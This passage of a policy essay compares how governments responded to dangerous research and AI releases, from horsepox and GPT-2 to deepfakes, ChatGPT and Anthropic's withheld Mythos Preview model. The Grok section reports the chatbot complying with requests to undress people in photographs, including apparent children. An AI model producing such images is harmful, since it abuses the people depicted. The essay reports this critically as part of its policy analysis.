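Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, replied that the medical case was weak because smallpox vaccines already existed, and that the work made it easier for others to recreate smallpox. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned against spreading information that could help someone cause a pandemic. Their objections are strongest against the decision to publish the methods, because Evans had already informed international officials in 2016 and governments did not need the laboratory details to prepare for synthetic smallpox.

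Governments did not respond quickly. The American policy of 2012 would not have covered the horsepox experiment even if a federally funded laboratory had done it, because horsepox was not one of the 15 agents on its list. Britain had the same kind of drafting problem with cloning. In 2024 the United States set rules on where federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA. The horsepox experiment was at most one influence on these rules, because they came out of an executive order on AI and the government had already issued voluntary guidance to DNA suppliers in 2010.

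### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In March 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that one of their models had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new. The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld the list. A Swiss government laboratory had asked them to think about misuse for a conference, and they published their findings to warn colleagues who had never considered their work dangerous. They called for better ethics training and suggested controlling access to such models.

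Specialists in AI policy still cite the report, but no legislature is known to have passed a law because of it. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI 19 months after the report, directing officials to study chemical and biological risks. The order also responded to many other concerns, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The absence of a law is weak evidence that announcements fail to prompt legislation, because the researchers were mainly addressing other scientists. Lawmakers could also reasonably wonder how much the danger had increased, since a model can predict that a molecule would be poisonous without showing that anyone could make it. Releasing the model would not have answered that question, and it would have given the same capability to anyone who wanted it.

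### Balloons over Mexico

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, provoked a response from a national government in about three weeks. Its founder, Luke Iseman, supports solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. In 2022 he launched two balloons from the Mexican state of Baja California without seeking official permission. They carried a little sulphur dioxide. *MIT Technology Review* reported the launches that December. Iseman described the project as partly a business and partly a provocation, and hoped it would advance the public debate and the science.

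On 13 January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country. It objected that the company Make Sunsets had given no notice and had not obtained the consent of the government or local communities. The company suspended its plans in Mexico and launched balloons in Nevada the following month.

The balloons carried far too little gas to affect the climate, so the ministry was reacting to what the company had done without permission and what others might do on a larger scale. The ministry responded quickly, but its announcement was not a statute and did not stop the company from launching elsewhere. Tennessee and Florida did pass laws against geoengineering in 2024 and 2025, but many supporters of those laws were motivated by conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, so the balloons were probably a minor cause.

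Iseman wanted more geoengineering, but Mexico responded by announcing a ban. A developer that releases a dangerous AI system to obtain particular rules runs a similar risk, because it cannot choose how alarmed lawmakers respond.

### Soares on warning shots

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to make governments act but small enough for humanity to survive. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted that even a disaster would lead to good policy. He argued that the COVID-19 pandemic was a warning shot about biological risk, and that governments still failed to do what was needed. His main example was gain-of-function research, which the US government continued to fund even though many people suspected it had caused the pandemic.

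The argument depends on comparing advanced AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous. Few companies or voters benefit directly from the virus research, so governments should find it much easier to stop than advanced AI, which earns large profits and has military uses. If they did not stop the virus research after millions of deaths, they are unlikely to control AI after a smaller accident.

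One objection Soares considers is that he misunderstands what governments would need to do about AI. Another is that their response depends on whether people with sensible advice are senior enough. Readers of his essay added that governments have done harder things, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, so one failure does not show that they always fail. The pandemic was also an ambiguous warning about research, because scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory or with infected animals. An AI accident with a known cause might be harder to dismiss.

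Soares's example was accurate in 2022 but no longer is. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and to suspend it in the United States while officials wrote a new policy. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also set aside a 2024 oversight policy that universities had prepared for and that was due to take effect on 6 May.

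The White House missed its 120-day deadline to replace that policy, as Reason (2025) reported. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and officials released it eight days later. It forbids federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by, for example, making a pathogen more contagious or helping it evade vaccines. Borderline projects can receive funding if an independent body finds that they fall outside the ban. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

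The policy applies to any biological agent, not only to those on a list. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it therefore prohibits federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also covers the recreation of extinct agents, which the horsepox team had done nine years earlier, but it would not have bound that team, which worked in Canada with private money. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, although Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor how AI affects biology.

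Soares doubted that a disaster would bring good policy, and experts disagree about whether this policy is good. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

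Much of the policy is also unfinished. Agencies have until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until mid-November to give universities detailed guidance. The policy acknowledges that only a statute could stop all such research, including work without government funding. Members of Congress had introduced several bills on the subject by May 2025, but Congress has not passed one. A future president could reverse the whole policy without going through Congress.

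The pandemic probably made the order possible, but it does not explain why the order came more than five years later. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how scientists had largely kept the argument about risky research among themselves until COVID-19. The pandemic turned it into a partisan dispute, and strong action followed a change of president. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been on the agenda since 2020, and the politics changed in 2025.

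This history refutes the prediction that governments would never act on the warning. It is more consistent with Soares's broader pessimism, because the response was slow, is easy to reverse and has critics even among people who wanted tighter control. Anyone who accepts a dangerous AI release in the hope that an accident will lead to good rules would have to allow for years of exposure to the danger before any rules arrived.

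### Mirror bacteria

The same policy contains a ban that no accident prompted. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread with little to stop them. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

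Nineteen months later, while the danger was still hypothetical, the American policy barred federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", among other things. Wain-Hobson called the ban excellent and said it matched what many of the scientists behind the *Science* article had in mind.

However, the ban is a footnote in a policy that officials were already writing because of COVID-19 and the 2025 order. The scientists had a clear and widely publicised proposal ready when the opportunity came, just as legislators in the 1980s added cloning clauses to laws on fertility treatment. A separate policy on mirror life might have taken much longer. Huxiu reports that no government has passed legislation against mirror life and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it now. Like the cloning bans, the restriction was also easy to adopt because there was no industry to oppose it.

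### Comparing the cases

The table measures each delay from the date when the danger became public.

| Case | Level of availability | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firesheep, October 2010 | General release | Facebook and Twitter offered full encryption, and a senator wrote to companies | 3 to 5 months |
| H5N1 papers, December 2011 | Announcement, with methods withheld | US review policy for federally funded research | 100 days |
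| Horsepox, July 2017 | Announcement, then published methods | US funding ban that covers extinct agents, written mainly for other reasons | 9 years |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | Incident, with a disputed cause | US executive order on gain-of-function research | 5 years |
| Drug-discovery model, March 2022 | Announcement | No law known to have resulted from it | None known |
| Make Sunsets, December 2022 | Demonstration | Mexico announced a prohibition | 3 weeks |
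| Mirror bacteria, December 2024 | Idea | US funding ban | 19 months |

Greater availability did not bring faster official action in these cases. The two quickest government responses followed a demonstration and an announcement, while the response to the pandemic came five years later. Firesheep is the best example of a release that worked, but the response came from companies that could fix the problem themselves. None of the responses in the table is a statute, so the cases also give little evidence that a warning alone can make legislatures pass laws.

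Seven cases can't establish a pattern, and people remember them partly because most of them got a response. Suppose 100 people demonstrate dangers and ten get a response. If historians remember all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, demonstrations will appear to work two times in three, although the true rate is one in ten. Firesheep, for example, had three predecessors that exposed the same weakness and changed very little. They are remembered mainly because Butler and Gallagher mentioned them when explaining their own success.

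The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making quiet demonstrations look less effective than they are. When a researcher privately shows a company a flaw and the company repairs it, the case may never attract publicity, and histories of famous releases leave it out. A fairer test would choose the demonstrations before anyone knew the results, for example by randomly selecting which legislators see a system at work.

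## AI systems released to the public and the laws that followed

Three kinds of AI release have drawn particular attention from lawmakers. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for most of a year. Deepfake tools, which make convincing fake images, video or audio of real people, were free to anyone almost from the start. ChatGPT reached a mass audience within days of its launch in November 2022. Comparing the dates in each case shows how long officials took to hold a hearing, use an existing power or pass a statute, and what they had drafted before the release.

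### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could often continue it for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full model, because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI instead published a smaller version, about 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

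Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI told him that staff tried the model internally during 2018, and that people warned against releasing it before the American midterm elections. By the winter it could write fake news about Brexit. OpenAI also noticed Google working on similar text generators and wanted to shape the discussion first. The interviewee said the decision to hold back the model was partly symbolic. OpenAI expected that researchers would one day have to withhold dangerous work and wanted them to start practising.

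OpenAI published a larger version in May and offered the two largest to partners in AI and security research. It published the next size in August and the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), 264 days after the announcement. The company's partners at Cornell University had found that people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

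The February announcement was meant for governments as well as researchers. OpenAI urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misusing systems like GPT-2. It did not ask for a law restricting the model. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers had to help decide what to publish, but might not be able to solve the wider problem of misuse. OpenAI was therefore relying on an announcement, some published samples and a weaker model to give society advance warning.

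### Hype, replication and openness

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. EFF complained that the company had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics, and that it had listed dangers without analysing them. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. EFF argued that no manufacturer could fix the public's readiness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had given no date for publication.

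Other critics said that withholding the model was pointless because people would soon copy it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that an organisation could reproduce it for about $100,000, though it would probably take at least a couple of months. He thought the delay would give people time to prepare but not stop a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Before OpenAI's final release, graduate students at Brown University publicly released a full-size copy, and the software company Salesforce publicly released a comparable model called CTRL.

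Several developers voluntarily followed OpenAI's example. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists a start-up that released only a smaller version of its own text generator and a programmer who replicated the full GPT-2 but decided not to publish it. The makers of GROVER, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, also held back its largest version, though they had started the project partly because OpenAI gave academics so little access to GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that people in AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's experiment, but that researchers had not agreed on firm rules by the end of 2019.

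The dispute over openness came closest to the availability argument. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the AI magazine The Gradient, distinguished in its article *OpenAI* between destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He accepted strict control of the most dangerous destructive technologies but thought deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. He argued that few people outside the field read OpenAI's blog, while products built on an open model can reach a wide audience. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI set a release date.

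Howard, who had warned about such models for some time, wrote that "people don't tend to take it seriously until they can actually see it happening". He credited OpenAI with alerting people by showing what GPT-2 could do while keeping it closed. But he also worried that a tool stays "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot use it, and he did not know whether OpenAI should release the full model.

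Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, took the opposite view to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that withholding the model had started a discussion that lawmakers and researchers needed to have. He would have favoured delaying the release by a fixed number of months if he had believed the law would catch up in that time. But he thought a promise to release the model once better laws existed would sound like a threat.

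Zelikman was probably right that withholding GPT-2 made it newsworthy. Only a few months earlier, Google had published BERT, another powerful language model, in full. EFF credits BERT with a wave of new research, but it caused far less public argument than GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 wrote much better prose, which newspapers could show readers more easily than a score on a reading test.

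### Researchers who left misuse to governments

Several of the critics Shevlane interviewed said that dealing with misuse was a job for governments. An American researcher argued that the remedy was to stop harmful uses, which researchers had no power to do, and called it "a policy problem." A doctoral student thought researchers should explain the risks they create but leave the solution to society, because they are not experts in economics or regulation. A professor compared GPT-2 to a pen, which someone could use to stab a person in the eye.

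Around the time they released CTRL, researchers at Salesforce similarly argued that governance should not centre on the people who trained a model, because users adapt it after its release. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting BERT to a particular task cost about $3. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from such figures, arguing that because few organisations can afford the training, the developer has real influence over how people use a model and gives up that influence by publishing the weights.

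Governments can be left to deal with misuse only if they respond in time. If the availability argument is correct, anyone who favours immediate publication must accept a period of unregulated misuse. Shevlane feared something similar, predicting that under existing publication habits, state regulation would arrive "only once all the most important questions have been answered".

The interviews are good evidence of what AI researchers thought in those years, but not of how legislators behave. Some of the interviewees also had a stake in the answer. Shevlane points out that people who build a technology find it convenient to believe that its effects depend entirely on others.

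### What Congress did about machine-written text

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, four months after the company announced GPT-2. By then the company had published only the small and medium versions of the model. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he described GPT-2 and its staged release, and said that AI usually advances faster than policymakers respond. He suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually be necessary. For the time being he wanted officials to have better information, because they could not respond quickly to something they did not know about.

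The House Intelligence Committee was already interested in deepfakes before OpenAI announced GPT-2, which was not the main reason for the hearing. Adam Schiff, who chaired the committee, had joined two colleagues in September 2018 in asking the intelligence agencies for a report on deepfakes. The title of the committee's hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), does not mention language models. AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) reported that a crudely altered video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, was fresh in everyone's mind. OpenAI's announcement gave Clark something new to tell the committee.

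Congress passed its first law on deepfakes that December as part of a $738 billion defence bill, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* required the Director of National Intelligence to report within 180 days on how foreign governments might use deepfakes and "machine-generated text", and to tell Congress whenever a foreign government aimed either one at American elections. The law placed no duty on companies that make or sell the systems that produce them.

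President Trump signed the 2019 law 45 days after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, but the release was probably not the cause. On 24 October, 12 days before the release, the Senate took up a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to report on digital forgeries. The bill's definition of a forgery already included text (Congressional Record, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019*, 2019). Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* (2020) describes a later version as broader than the 2019 law because it was not limited to foreign actors. Congress enacted the later version in January 2021, requiring a yearly report for five years (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004*, 2021).

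These laws required officials to study text generators, much as OpenAI had asked, but did not restrict anyone's use of them. The announcement may have helped get text included in the definitions. The full release led to no visible change in the law, perhaps because little harm followed. Congressional interest also faded. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Congress removed the requirement for annual updates to the intelligence report. The change was probably routine, but it does not fit the idea that a successful launch makes legislators act at once.

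### Sexual and political deepfakes

Deepfake software was released much less cautiously than GPT-2. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. A free program that let others do the same appeared in January 2018. When Clark prepared his testimony in 2019, he could find numerous free tools online, including some that ran in a web browser. Nobody could withhold the technology, and it harmed people from the beginning.

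Reddit closed the original forum in February 2018. The first state law followed in March 2019, when Virginia extended its existing ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fabricated ones. In June 2019, Texas's governor signed a law banning deepfakes meant to influence elections. ASIS International's *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes* calls Texas the first state to ban deepfakes, which is true only of election deepfakes. California passed laws on both intimate and election deepfakes that October.

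About 15 months after the tools appeared, Virginia responded to harm that was already common. Texas and California acted on election deepfakes before anyone had shown that one had affected an American election. Their laws came after general release but before a serious incident, which is consistent with a strict version of the availability argument but not with the idea that legislators need victims before they act.

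Congress took much longer to help the actual victims of deepfakes. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 videos online in 2019 and classified 96 percent as pornographic. Yet that year's federal law dealt with foreign propaganda, which fit into the annual defence bill as a national security issue. Congress almost always passes that bill, and a ban on sexual deepfakes had no comparable route. Zhang's remedy of public awareness did not help these victims either, because a pornographic fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is false.

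Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, after teenagers in Texas and New Jersey had campaigned against fake nude pictures that boys at their schools had made of them. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It came nearly seven and a half years after the first tools for making such images. Judging by the vote, almost nobody opposed the aim, so the delay had more to do with the problem's low priority than with disagreement over the solution.

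### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026. A few days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

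Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. Parliament had passed a law in June 2025 making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, but ministers did not bring that part into force until early February, about six weeks after the scandal began. In December, before the scandal, they had also promised to ban apps designed to undress people in images.

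The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January. At the time, the Parliament and member states were considering amendments to the EU's AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone some of the Act's rules. Legislators added a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban became law seven months after the scandal, which is fast for the EU. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month, and the ban applies from 2 December.

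These responses came years after the capability became available. An app called DeepNude offered to undress women in photographs as early as June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Grok made the practice free and public on a large social network, with one identifiable company responsible. Lawmakers were also fortunate that Britain had an offence ready to bring into force and that the EU had a suitable bill under discussion. Without them, the same scandal might have led to investigations and speeches but no new criminal law or ban for years.

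### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, responded 18 days later, on 8 February, by announcing that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one in an automated call.

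The FCC could act so quickly because it was interpreting a law that already restricted artificial voices. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general had supported the same interpretation shortly before the New Hampshire call. The incident gave the FCC a reason to complete the work it had begun. The ruling came about a year after the start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023.

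Enforcement was slower and relied on a different law. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million for disguising the number it came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The case shows that regulators can respond quickly to a new technology when they already have the power to act, but not that Congress would have banned such calls in 18 days if that had required a new law.

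### ChatGPT and the rules that were already in draft

Italy took the first important enforcement action against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, four months after the launch, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority acted under the EU's general privacy law, in effect since 2018, and cited a recent leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

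The Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. It had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. The Act that came into force in August 2024 has a chapter on these systems. ChatGPT was released between these dates, so people often credit it with the change.

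EU member states began drafting rules for general-purpose AI about a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate laws, added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. The article mostly exempted developers of such systems. In May 2022 France circulated a stricter version, under which developers would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI if customers might use their systems for high-risk purposes. Ambassadors from the member states unanimously approved a text containing such duties on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT's launch. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, less than a week after the launch.

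OpenAI was already trying to influence these drafts. According to documents that TIME published in June 2023, the company sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. This lobbying suggests that rules affecting such models were already under consideration.

ChatGPT's release probably made the EU's rules stricter, though it did not start them. The Council's version of the AI Act gave the Commission up to 18 months after the Act came into force to decide how the rules applied. Developers could avoid the duties by stating in good faith that customers must not use their systems for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version, which placed obligations directly on companies that train large models. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to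 document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Stage | Date | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No separate rules |
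| Slovenian draft | November 2021 | Developers mostly exempt |
| French draft | May 2022 | Some high-risk requirements |
| Council text approved by ambassadors | 18 November 2022 | Similar duties, with details left for later |
| ChatGPT launched | 30 November 2022 | |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Direct duties for developers of large models |
| Final Act in force | August 2024 | Duties for all developers, and more for the most powerful models |

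ChatGPT's release increased opposition to AI regulation as well as support for it. By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT with codes of conduct, partly to protect European AI companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The commercial boom that followed ChatGPT had given those companies more political importance. A developer that hopes a release will lead to regulation should expect it to create opponents of regulation too.

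The EU's drafts disprove the popular version of the availability argument, in which nothing happens until a technology reaches ordinary voters. They do not disprove the argument entirely. OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3 since 2020 and dropped its waiting list in November 2021, so officials were writing rules for a technology that people outside the company could use. China also acted early. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, its regulators issued rules on synthetic media that covered AI-generated text as well as deepfakes.

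### Order, delay and cause

The delays vary much more with the kind of response than with the kind of release.

| Starting point | Policy response | Grade | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announced, February 2019 | Testimony to a House committee | Hearing | 4 months |
| GPT-2 announced, February 2019 | US law requiring a report | Statute, with no duties for companies | 10 months |
| First deepfake tools, late 2017 | Virginia's ban on sexual deepfakes | Statute | About 15 months |
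| First deepfake tools, late 2017 | Take It Down Act | Statute | Nearly 7½ years |
| Robocall, January 2024 | FCC ruling | Executive action | 18 days |
| Robocall, January 2024 | FCC fine | Enforcement | 8 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italian order | Enforcement of an existing law | 4 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU AI Act in force | Statute, already in draft | 20 months |
| Grok scandal, December 2025 | British offence brought into force | Executive action under a new statute | About 6 weeks |
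| Grok scandal, December 2025 | EU ban | Statute | 7 months |

These delays can vary greatly depending on the starting point. The FCC took 18 days to act counting from the robocall, but about a year counting from the release of the voice-cloning service. Someone who believes that incidents matter will choose the first date, and someone who believes that availability matters will choose the second, but we can't determine from either figure who is right.

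The order of events can rule out a cause more easily than it can prove one. ChatGPT launched on 30 November, so it cannot have caused the Council's draft of the AI Act, which ambassadors approved on 18 November. Parliament's stricter version came after the launch, but members might have strengthened the Council's text even if ChatGPT had not been released.

Measuring the effect of release would require knowing what lawmakers would have done if the developer had announced the same system but kept it closed. ChatGPT offers only a rough comparison. Politicians had shown little interest in its underlying model while only developers used it, so popularity seems to have mattered more than formal access. But ChatGPT was also better at conversation than earlier systems, so it might have attracted attention even if it had only been a well-publicised demonstration.

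China is another imperfect test of whether a technology must be available before regulators act. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there, but Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, a year before the EU's Act came into force. However, Chinese companies were preparing or already offering their own chatbots, some Chinese users reached ChatGPT through foreign connections, and the government can issue binding rules without a legislature's approval. ChatGPT's release abroad may have been enough to prompt the rules, but a convincing announcement without a release might have been enough too.

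## Government responses to restricted AI models in 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 allow a better comparison of how officials treat withheld and released AI models than ChatGPT did. Within six months, the US government dealt with an Anthropic model that only vetted organisations could use, a closely related model on general release, a series of break-ins by AI agents, and an OpenAI model whose strongest hacking abilities the company withheld. The comparison is still rough because officials learned from each event before the next, and because the government and Anthropic were already fighting in court when this period began.

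### Mythos Preview and the first official reactions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

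The first official reaction came the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. On 10 April the Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders to discuss the same risk, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

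Bessent and Powell met the bankers on the day Anthropic announced the model, so they can't have been reacting only to the public announcement. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". These private talks had probably prepared officials to act by the time of the announcement.

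It is less clear who decided to withhold the model. Anthropic presented this as its own choice. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis of the meeting, says Anthropic decided after internal testing and then worked with the federal government to give vetted companies access. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If Hassett was right, the government already had the restriction it wanted and had little reason to impose one by law.

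Eight days after the announcement, British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that only a few highly skilled criminals could do before, such as finding weaknesses in software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview. Ofcom cited that evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black), and said it would check on their progress. By 11 May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planning to brief banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

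None of these steps placed a new legal duty on companies that build AI models. Officials focused on possible victims, such as banks and utilities. This made sense if other developers would soon have similar models, because a rule that bound only Anthropic would not have protected a bank from a rival's model a year later.

The European Union's AI Act already covered powerful models placed on the EU market, but it is debatable whether that includes a model that a developer makes available only to chosen partners. The amendments that entered into force in July 2026 were proposed five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have prompted them.

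The response to Mythos Preview shows that finance ministers and central bankers will act on a danger before the public can use the technology. It is weaker evidence that they will act on an announcement alone, because about 50 companies were already using the model, a government institute had tested it, and officials had received private briefings. This was therefore a case of gated access with unusually well-informed regulators.

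### The executive order of 2 June

The White House spent the following weeks drafting an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and his staff had invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office, but he cancelled hours before the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

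Twelve days later he signed a slightly weaker version in private. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let officials use the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials choose together.

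The order places the 30-day review before even gated access, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. If the review system had existed in April and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have examined Mythos Preview for a month before Amazon or Apple received it.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Lennett notes that the May draft contained the same restriction, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Other parts of the order gave government agencies 30 days to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse through which companies could share software flaws and fixes.

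*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the order's draft and final text. The final order shortened the period of government access, which the draft had set at up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted cut to 14. It also included the Secretary of Commerce in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former lawyer for Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry, but said the fear that a voluntary system would later become compulsory remained.

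Critics attacked the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it gave officials an open-ended way to pressure developers while pretending that cooperation was optional. Both could be right. The order does not penalize companies that refuse to cooperate, but a company that depends on the government for contracts and export permission may not feel free to refuse.

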